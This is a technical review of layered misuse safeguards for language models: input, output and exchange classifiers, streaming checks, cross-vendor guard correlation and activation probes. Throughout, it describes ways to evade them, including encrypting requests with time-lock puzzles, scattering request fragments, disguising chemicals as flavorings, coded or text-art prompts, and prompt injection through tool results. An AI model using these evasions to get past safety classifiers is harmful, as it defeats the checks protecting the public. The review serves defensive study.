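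In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then uses a text generator to hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt, substituting them for the random numbers that normally help the generator choose words. The model recovers both, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

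The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that harmless prompts vary a lot, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals when it runs. It also relies on a model built to look for hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge is contrived. The theorem therefore shows that some possible models can't be protected by a fast input filter. It doesn't give a bypass rate for any real filter or show that this attack works on today's chatbots.

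A capable model may be able to interpret disguised text that a smaller classifier can't. A developer could use a filter as capable as the model, but that would be expensive, and the developer would then have to make sure the filter was trustworthy.

Reading the answer can help because the model has already decoded the request by then. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even when the filter runs longer than the model, but the proof covers answers whose harmful content is itself locked inside a puzzle. They note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Instructions for making a weapon are usually closer to that easy case, since the person who asked must be able to understand them.

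### Screening an answer while the model writes it

Most chatbots display text as the model produces it, so an output classifier has to judge unfinished answers. *SentGuard* (2026) compares two extremes. Checking after every token allows the fastest response but requires a classifier call for each token and often means judging a fragment. Checking once at the end gives the classifier the full answer, but too late to interrupt it. *SentGuard* checks after each sentence instead.

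An unfinished answer may be heading toward harm without containing any yet. Some classifiers learn to detect the point where an answer has become harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained theirs to forecast harm instead. They had four models each write four continuations of every partial answer, had a judge score the 16 completed answers, and used the average score as the training target. An answer that has led up to the first step of a dangerous procedure but not yet given it therefore scores high.

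Sharma and colleagues' output classifier also predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, but it learns from the single ending each training example had. In one version, its score at any point is the highest it has reached so far, which matches how the system behaves because it can't undo a decision to stop.

Kavumba and colleagues tested their largest classifier on 813 harmful answers. In 92.6% of cases, it raised an alarm by the end of the sentence marked as harmful. It raised the alarm later in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. A classifier of the same size that detects harm already present was on time in 89.9% of cases and missed 7.9%. An alarm that counted as on time could still come after the user had seen most of the harmful sentence.

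In 91% of these answers, the harmful sentence was the first one. An attacker could make the task harder by getting the model to open with something harmless. Mishra and colleagues raise the same concern about their finding that the first 30% of an answer gives classifiers most of the information they need.

Whether users see text produced before the alarm depends on the settings. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. By default, the system holds each chunk of text until the safeguards have scanned it. In the other mode, it sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, so a harmful chunk can reach the user before the system blocks the rest.

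When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer, the customer's software receives a refusal code along with any text already generated. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the software must then remove or reword the message that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, or the refusals will continue. An application could hide the partial answer from its users, but someone who connects to the model directly already has it. Stopping an answer after the first step of a long procedure still withholds most of the help, but stopping does much less good if the dangerous part is one short fact.

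### How two separate classifiers can miss the same attack

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's paired classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text and have the model reassemble them. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavorings. Some disguised answers make sense only to someone who has read the request.

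Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code, because the output classifier wouldn't be able to interpret the coded answers. But if an attacker hides the setup from the input classifier, the output classifier receives an answer it can't interpret.

Suppose that among 100,000 exchanges, 100 requests set up a private vocabulary, mostly for games, and 1,000 answers contain a recipe. Ten exchanges have both, and in two of those the ingredients stand for dangerous chemicals. To stop these two, the input classifier would have to block all 100 requests, or the output classifier all 1,000 recipes. Either would block too many harmless exchanges, so both classifiers let the two harmful ones through. An exchange classifier could use the vocabulary in the request to decode the recipe and block only those two.

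A developer can get part of this benefit by letting separate layers share information. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a design for chatbots that consult documents, in which an early layer passes a warning flag to a later one. In the example, a flag for private vocabulary would narrow the search to the ten exchanges with both features, but it wouldn't identify the two harmful ones because it doesn't include the meaning of the words.

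These disguises also make the model's help less reliable for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised output to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less.

### The exchange-classifier experiment

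*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) introduced a classifier that reads the whole transcript, and reported progress against jailbreaks in one narrow subject. Cunningham and colleagues later tested an exchange classifier at a much larger scale. It first assesses the request alone, as an input classifier would, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, with the conversation as context. They found that their ordinary input classifier could do this without special training.

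Paid testers attacked the old pair and the new classifier, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five questions, it got answers that scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | One exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
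| Classifier that reads the answer | Smaller internal model | Based on Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Relative computing cost of the classifiers | 100% | 150% |
| Refusals in live traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier achieved its lower vulnerability rate without refusing more. Both systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations, and the exchange classifier refused less of Anthropic's live traffic.

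The counts are too small to show that the exchange classifier was more robust. At the old pair's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and the red-teamers found two. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time (one-sided exact test, *p* ≈ 0.25). The 95% interval for its vulnerability rate runs from about one twentieth to about twice the old pair's rate. Even this interval assumes that the queries were independent.

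The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this affected the comparison much, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A bigger problem is that the exchange classifier used a larger model to read answers than the old output classifier did. The larger model accounts for the extra computation, and it might have caught more attacks even without seeing the request. A fairer test would protect the same model with classifiers of equal size.

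A later cascade of exchange classifiers had almost the same rate, with five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. This makes the first result a little more credible, although the cascade used newer classifiers and the red-teamers faced some different questions.

Two classifiers that each see only the request or only the answer can therefore both miss an attack that a single classifier could catch by seeing both. When the harm is visible only in the combination, a developer may gain more by showing one classifier both the request and the answer than by adding another that sees only one. The experiment doesn't establish how common such attacks are, or that one classifier that sees both is generally better than two that each see only one.

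### When to keep a separate classifier

Extra context can also make a classifier less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests and the answers that eight language models gave. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the requests changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. It also changed 8.4% of the verdicts on answers, even though the answers stayed the same. In a hand-checked sample of 150 of these changes, 64% were for the worse.

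*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that showing a guard model the request also systematically influenced its verdict on the answer, though harmless requests had little effect. In that test, the request was rarely needed because the answer alone usually made any harm clear.

One reason to keep an output classifier beside an exchange classifier is that the output classifier never reads the request, which an attacker can fill with distracting text. The attacker can still influence the answer, so the protection is partial. Cunningham and colleagues note that the two kinds of classifier could work together, but they tested the exchange classifier without a separate output classifier, so their experiment doesn't show how much one would add.

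An exchange classifier already checks the request before the model answers, so the case for a separate input classifier is weaker. A second check could still be worthwhile if it used a different base model or different training data. Mishra and colleagues favor monitoring the answer, but suggest keeping a check on requests for the most severe kinds of harm.

A developer can also add a layer that assesses the whole conversation but doesn't block anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude do this after each answer and assign the conversation a priority for human review. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the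 high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself miss some kinds of misuse. But Zhang and colleagues report that the method also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

### Agents that read web pages and use tools

An AI agent receives text from more sources than a chatbot does, and it can act as well as write. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's input safeguards have to cover user messages, tool results and stored memory, and its output safeguards have to cover harmful text, unsafe code and unsafe actions.

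A person could also split up a harmful request by putting part of it on a web page and asking the agent, in harmless words, to follow the page. A classifier that reads only the person's message would find nothing wrong. The classifier needs to see the page too, but results from She and colleagues suggest that adding documents to its input could make its verdicts less reliable. A single harmless passage caused most of the changed verdicts, and adding more passages changed few others. Having the guard models reason for longer, or telling them to expect retrieved documents, helped only slightly.

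A developer could have one classifier read the full record and another read only the user's message and the agent's proposed action. The second would be harder to distract with a long web page, while the first could find instructions hidden in it. Nobody has shown how much better the pair would perform than the full-record classifier alone, so the developer would have to test it.

Timing also matters more for agents. If a classifier stops a chatbot halfway through an answer, the user may have read a harmful sentence, but if it flags an agent's email after it is sent, it is too late to stop any of the message. The check therefore has to finish before the tool runs. By then the classifier can read the complete command, so it doesn't have to predict the rest as it would with a half-written answer. It may still need the earlier commands to recognize a harmful task split into harmless steps.

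## Do classifiers from other model families and vendors make different mistakes?

Two classifiers that read the same text may still miss different requests if they learned from different material. Developers often try to achieve this by choosing a second classifier from another model family (a line of related models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen) or by buying one from another vendor. Models from different families make somewhat different mistakes, but the difference is smaller than one might expect from the variety of names. A more accurate second classifier often helps more than one chosen only for being different.

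### How often different models make the same mistake

Most of the evidence comes from general tests, because hundreds of models have answered the same public questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. Among the 71 models, when two both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among the 349, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

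Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement also rose by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation of accuracy in either model, so when both models are wrong, two strong models from rival companies may agree more often than two weak models from one company. Some ties between models are also hard to see from outside. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking them.

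These figures don't transfer directly to safeguards. A classifier that labels requests harmful or harmless has only one possible wrong answer for each request, so two such classifiers always agree when both are wrong. For a safeguard stack, the important figure is how often both are wrong on the same request.

Chen measured how strongly failures correlate between 15 models from nine providers. On a mix of fairly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.528 between models of the same family and 0.459 between models of different families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.402 and 0.380, respectively. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, lowering the correlation from 0.528 to 0.459 reduces the share that both miss from 5.8% to 5.1%.

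Models from many different families can still all fail on the hardest cases. The 67 models in Chen's mathematics test came from 21 families, yet all failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model with one shared difficulty factor, fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted that they would all fail on 2.1%. The observed figure was about 2.5 times as high, but it is based on only 17 problems, and the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.4.

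### The effective number of votes

Some systems ask several models to judge the same item and follow the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges such a panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. If the average correlation stays the same, adding judges can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

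The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar test sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. By the same measure, Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 5.79 effective votes on the first set, so the questions alone don't explain why the models' mistakes overlap so much.

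The effective number of votes describes majority voting, so it understates how many harmful requests the panel could catch in a stack where any layer can block. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items, while the best judge alone was wrong on 28.2%. If misses on harmful requests followed this pattern, the nine together would miss far fewer than the best judge alone. But the stack would also block every harmless request that any one of the judges wrongly flagged.

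### Why lower correlation may not reduce shared misses

The joint bypass rate is the product of the two models' miss rates plus an amount added by the correlation between their misses. Choosing a second model from another family may reduce the amount added by correlation, but it may also increase the product if the new model is less accurate.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured both parts. They trained linear probes on 15 open models to judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two probes accepted the same false claim. This corresponds to two safeguards passing the same harmful request. The table covers the three families with more than one model in the test. Mass-mean and logistic are two ways of setting a probe's weights.

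| Probe and pairing | Expected if errors were independent | Added by correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30 with mass-mean probes and from 0.42 to 0.38 with logistic probes. This removed about one in eleven shared errors with mass-mean probes, but slightly higher individual error rates cancelled the benefit with logistic probes. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the drops in correlation and shared errors were not statistically clear.

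Individual pairs varied far more, with both models accepting anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. Knowing that two models come from different families is therefore little help in predicting how that particular pair will behave.

### What nominally different guard models share

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces Llama Guard 3 to Meta's Llama 3 models and Qwen3Guard to Alibaba's Qwen3. Base models and training data overlap among five well-known guards.

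| Guard model | Developer | Base model | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | Llama 3 | base family with NemoGuard |
| NemoGuard | NVIDIA | Llama 3 | base family with Llama Guard 3 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B | training data with PolyGuard |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | an academic team | Qwen2.5 | training data with WildGuard, base family with Qwen3Guard |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | base family with PolyGuard-Qwen |

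Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard come from different vendors but share a base model family. WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen are built on different families, but PolyGuard's training data includes translations of WildGuard's. OpenAI's GPT-4 labeled WildGuard's data, so both guards could make the same mistakes on kinds of requests that GPT-4 mislabeled, even though neither has an OpenAI base model.

Classifiers from different model families can make the same mistakes if they learn from the same guard model's labels. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes for several model families, all trained to reproduce Llama Guard 3's verdicts. A stack of such probes would look diverse, but each would have learned Llama Guard 3's mistakes as correct answers. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*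 (2026) warns of the same problem in small classifiers that learn from a larger one. The developers corrected two of the larger model's blind spots by hand, but they found those two only because their data happened to reveal them.

Base models with different names may still be related through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models, and that volunteers have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. Guards built from the resulting models could share weaknesses that came from R1 or Claude.

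A test set can favor detectors from one model family. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 detectors from 17 developers. In the first run, a small Mistral model won by a wide margin, catching 97% of harmful items. A Mistral model had also written the synthetic test items. After another model paraphrased those items, the winner's rate fell to 94%, while the other detectors' rates changed little. A developer who generates test attacks with one model family may therefore misjudge how well a guard from the same family would handle real attacks.

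### Combining detectors from two families

Jiao and colleagues tested whether detectors built on two model families complement each other. They built four detectors, each reading the internal activations of a different Qwen3 or Llama 3 model, and trained a small network to merge their scores. The best single detector averaged 86.7% across seven benchmarks on F1, a measure that balances missed harmful items against false positives. The best combination, two Qwen detectors and one Llama detector, averaged 87.7%.

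Jiao and colleagues conclude that combinations of different families tend to beat same-family pairs. Their results for pairs don't support this.

| Pair | Families | Better detector alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B and Llama3.2-1B | different | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B | same | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.2-1B | different | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama3.2-1B and Llama3.1-8B | same | 86.3% | 85.8% |
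| Qwen3-0.6B and Llama3.1-8B | different | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B | different | 86.7% | 85.2% |

The best pair mixed families, but the four mixed pairs averaged 86.05%, slightly below the 86.4% average for the two same-family pairs. All three pairs that included the detector built on Llama3.1-8B did worse than their better member alone, while the other three pairs did better than theirs.

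All four detectors were trained on the same seven datasets, so the experiment tests only the effect of changing the base model. Detectors that also differed in training data might complement each other more.

### Do guard models miss the same requests?

Published comparisons usually give each guard's overall score, which doesn't show whether two guards miss the same items. Agreement figures are a little more informative. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The other two pairs of automated judges scored 0.47 and 0.48, so the pair that agreed most had different developers and different base models. However, kappa counts shared correct verdicts as well as shared mistakes.

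Guards also differ in how readily they flag text. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason at length before answering, found that Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged harmless text much more often than it missed harmful text, while Llama Guard 3 and 4 more often missed harmful text. Two versions from one vendor can therefore err in opposite directions, and guards from different vendors can err in the same direction.

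Some disguises defeat guards from many vendors at once. In the *TRACE* tests, two of the leading guards, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and PolyGuard-8B, scored only 35% and 30% F1 on answers to requests written in simple codes. Waibl and colleagues found a similar weakness to requests drawn as pictures made of text characters. Of 19 detectors, 17 caught less than half of these requests, and the other two also flagged most of the harmless requests drawn the same way. Adding a third or fourth vendor from that group would have done little against this disguise.

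The training data may matter more than the family. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 repeated a pattern first found in Qwen3Guard. It caught only 5% of one set of harmful requests that a model had answered. After the researchers fine-tuned it on sets of related harmful and harmless requests, it caught 90% of 105 requests they had held back. The base model was the same, so the change came entirely from the new training. But on a separate test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, false positives rose from 1.6% to 13.3%, even in the version designed to limit them.

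The most direct evidence on shared misses comes from Yang's test of four judges for AI agents. Three were Claude models, and Yang's records list the fourth as GPT-5.5. If a referral to a person counts as a miss, 32 of the 560 actions the judges should have blocked got past all three Claude judges. Adding GPT-5.5 caught 13 of those, leaving 19 that all four missed. Adding a Claude judge last, after the other three, caught only 0, 3 or 6 more actions, depending on which Claude judge it was.

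This apparent benefit of mixing vendors may partly reflect accuracy, because the GPT-5.5 judge was also the most accurate of the four, with 55 misses against 61 to 107 for the others. Yang also has no record of the judge's exact version or when it ran. For a better-documented comparison, Yang added a judge from DeepSeek and converted each pair's joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Two independent judges would count as 2 layers. Pairs of Claude judges counted as 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs that included the DeepSeek judge counted as 1.26 to 1.34. Yang therefore reports no vendor advantage among the well-documented pairs.

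### What a second vendor adds and costs

A second vendor can bring expertise that the first lacks. In Waibl and colleagues' prompt injection tests, PIGuard, a small dedicated detector, caught 92.1% of attacks with 0.3% false positives, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. The second vendor may also have a different policy on what counts as harmful, or data from users the first doesn't serve.

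With separate vendors, an update that weakens one classifier won't weaken the other at the same time, unless both vendors depend on the same model. If one vendor's service fails, the other vendor's classifier can keep screening, but the developer still has to decide whether to answer requests that only one classifier has checked.

Adding another vendor's classifier means another contract and another service to monitor. If the vendor hosts the classifier, the developer must also send users' messages to a second company, which may conflict with privacy promises or laws. The developer can avoid this by running an open guard model on its own servers, but then has to pay for the hardware and install updates.

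Vendors' categories may not match. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a content moderation system, translates other products' categories into its own, but some categories, including one for misinformation and one for promoting extremist content, have no equivalent. The team that built the small distilled classifiers decided not to compare them with other open guards because an approximate translation would itself have created disagreements. A developer can ignore the category names if the stack needs only a yes-or-no verdict, but not if it treats weapons, fraud and self-harm differently.

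An update can change a classifier's mistakes even if its name in the developer's software stays the same. In Yang's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5, given the same actions, missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. These counts treat a referral to a person as a catch. The version isn't the only influence, because an earlier run with somewhat different instructions, which Yang's records attribute to Sonnet 4.6, missed 38 and wrongly flagged 6.

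A failure correlation measured before such an update may no longer apply. Developers can reduce the risk by requesting a specific version, logging which version was used, and repeating the joint test whenever the version changes.

### Relying on a provider's filter

Some developers already depend on a second vendor's safety filter without having chosen it. A company that accesses a model through a cloud provider may also get the provider's filter, with no way to inspect or adjust it. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "borrowed safety" because the protection may disappear when the company changes its model or provider.

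One study ran the same 90 attacks on a team of cooperating AI agents, using five models in turn. The attacks hid instructions in tool results and stored memory, so they tested prompt injection, not harmful requests from users. GPT-5, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, resisted all 90. Azure's filter stopped 54 of them, and the model handled the other 36. Two Claude models and a Llama model also resisted all 90 with no provider filter, and a small Qwen model resisted 84.

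These counts record only what stopped each attack first. GPT-5 might have resisted many of the 54 attacks on its own, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection the company would lose by leaving Azure.

As an alternative, Hossain and colleagues built ChannelGuard, a check that the application's developer controls. It compares text passing between parts of the system with 20 known attack phrases and blocks sentences with a similar meaning. It reduced the success rate of attacks placed directly in a user's message from 80% to 3% on the Qwen model and from 77% to 10% on Llama. On GPT-5, the rate fell from 33% to 17%, but that difference could be due to chance.

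ChannelGuard barely helped against attackers who reworded their instructions to avoid the listed phrases. Attack success fell only from 63% to 60% on Qwen and didn't change on Llama or GPT-5. A check like this still works after a change of provider and gives the same result on the same text whichever model is running. But controlling a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it adds protection. ChannelGuard stopped all 90 hidden attacks on the Llama model, which had already resisted every one without it.

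### Is the second classifier different, or just better?

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports results for four guards, which are unnamed in its main results. One scored 97.6% F1 on a benchmark of harmful requests but 66.1% on a benchmark of jailbreaks. Another scored 78.4% and 96.9%. Combining these two might cover both weaknesses, but a third guard scored 98.1% and 96.4% by itself. A developer who had only the first guard would have gained from adding either the second or the third, and might have credited diversity for a gain that came mostly from better detection of jailbreaks.

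*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) separates the two effects more clearly. The researchers had three models review whether an operation was authorized, then used the saved verdicts to calculate what would happen if two reviewers both had to approve. Two of the reviewers, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, are from the same family, and the third is a different model, called Safeguard in the paper.

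| First reviewer | Added reviewer | Wrong approvals removed | Lawful approvals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | 260 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 109 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Safeguard | 1 | 171 |
| Safeguard | Qwen3.5-27B | 12 | 2 |

Adding the larger Qwen model to the smaller one greatly improved results, even though both belong to the same family. Adding the model from a different family to the larger Qwen model removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful operations, five of them because the added reviewer gave no usable response. In this test, almost all the benefit came from adding the best reviewer, regardless of its family.

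A second model also has fewer mistakes to correct when the first is accurate. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes outside models that predict whether a guard's verdict is right. One group of these models raised accuracy by 25.8 percentage points over a fairly weak guard from IBM, but by 13.6 points over a stronger one from OpenAI.

The formula for the joint bypass rate can be used to compare the benefit of a lower correlation with that of a lower miss rate. Suppose a developer's existing guard misses 10% of harmful requests. A second guard from the same family also misses 10%, and the correlation is 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within families using mass-mean probes. Together they would let through 4.2%. A guard from another family with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.26, their average across all mixed pairs, would reduce this to 3.3%. A same-family guard that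 missed 6.6% would do equally well, and one that missed 5% would do better, at 2.9%. These correlations come from judging true and false claims, so those for safeguards may be quite different.

Accuracy gaps of that size are common. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its guard beat dedicated guards from OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba by more than 10 points of F1, although the test used Iris's own safety policy. By comparison, the best combination in Jiao and colleagues' experiment gained one point.

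Choosing a classifier that makes different mistakes helps more when the candidates are about equally good. Chen found that, when quality was matched, a group of models with weakly correlated errors beat repeated answers from a single model. A developer choosing a second classifier could therefore test several candidates on requests that the first one let through. These could include a newer version from the same vendor and a copy of the first classifier retrained on recent misses.

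The candidates should have similar false positive rates, or the test will favor whichever flags the most. In Waibl and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

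## What do signals from inside the model add to classifiers that read text?

Classifiers from different companies still read the same words, so one well-disguised attack can get past several of them. An activation probe instead reads the protected model's internal activity. In Anthropic's tests, pairing a text classifier with a probe stopped more recorded attacks than pairing it with another text classifier, and the probe needed almost no extra computation. The benefit is less certain when an attacker tries to lower the probe's score.

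### From activations to an alarm

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. A probe can use one layer or several. Cunningham and colleagues joined the lists from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long list, *h*, for each token. As in any linear probe, a weighted sum gives the token's score, *z* = *w·h* + *b*, and a higher score means the exchange looks more harmful.

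One token is poor evidence, so the probe averages over several. Suppose 15 tokens in a chemistry answer score −2 and the name of a poison scores 8. The average is about −1.4, which is below a threshold of 0, so there is no alarm. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 3 would set it off. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens in training, but use a running average once the probe is in service:

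*aₜ* = *λzₜ* + (1 − *λ*)*aₜ₋₁*

Here *λ* is the share given to the newest token. The system has to remember only the last average, not the last 16 scores.

Training is harder than scoring because each label covers a whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless sentences before one gives dangerous steps. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to exp(*z*), so the highest-scoring tokens dominate and the opening can keep a low score. The probe let through the most attacks when they removed both this weighting and the averaging. It also did worse when it read fewer layers.

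For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the probe needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, because the model has already computed *h*. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A probe slows a running service slightly. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the slowdown from a probe at Reflection AI when each token was held back until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but this was a substantial addition to the four processors the model needed.

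### Does a probe make different mistakes?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two text classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of that size. They tested all three on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, none of them from people whose attacks had gone into the training data. They set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

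The probe on its own let through fewer attacks than the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the Haiku one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave the best result, far better than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

The scores also suggest that the probe and the text classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each detector's score, and the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the other text classifier's did. All three detectors learned from the same pool of exchanges, and the probe was trained to reproduce the scores of a third text classifier. A detector's input therefore seems to matter even when the training data and specification are nearly the same.

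The size of the benefit is less certain, because Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's mixing weight on the same exchanges they used to report results. This makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

A bigger problem is that the probe was more accurate than the small text classifier tested as the alternative partner, so some of its advantage may have come from accuracy rather than from making different mistakes. Comparing the probe with a text classifier that was equally accurate on its own would separate the two effects.

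### Anthropic's production cascade

In the production version, a probe screens every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs an exchange classifier based on Haiku 4.5 and mixes the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system stops an answer when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer continues. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier still gives −3, the final score is 0.85 and the answer stops, even though the classifier scored it as harmless.

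In the month-long shadow run, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier and an eighth of that of an earlier cascade in which both stages read text. The probe replaced the earlier cascade's first stage, which accounted for about 77% of that cascade's computation because it had to read everything. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

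Red-teamers found one serious failure in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, and five in the earlier cascade in 569,000. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favorable to the new one would occur about half the time. The reduction in compute is therefore much better established than any gain in robustness.

These counts also depend on who was attacking. Experts outside the paid testing program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its paid testers combined. The rate of one failure in 198,000 attempts may therefore understate how often the strongest attackers would succeed.

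The cascade also limits how much the two detectors can make up for each other's mistakes. The text classifier can clear harmless exchanges that the probe flagged, but it never receives an attack that stays below the probe's threshold. Lowering that threshold would send the classifier more attacks, along with more harmless traffic. Running both detectors on all traffic would remove this limit but lose most of the cascade's compute savings.

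### Google's probes and very long requests

János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* the probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read the request and conversation sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not its answer. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests buried in up to about a million tokens of code.

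| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 2% | 43% |
| Probe with sliding windows | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 2% | 42% |
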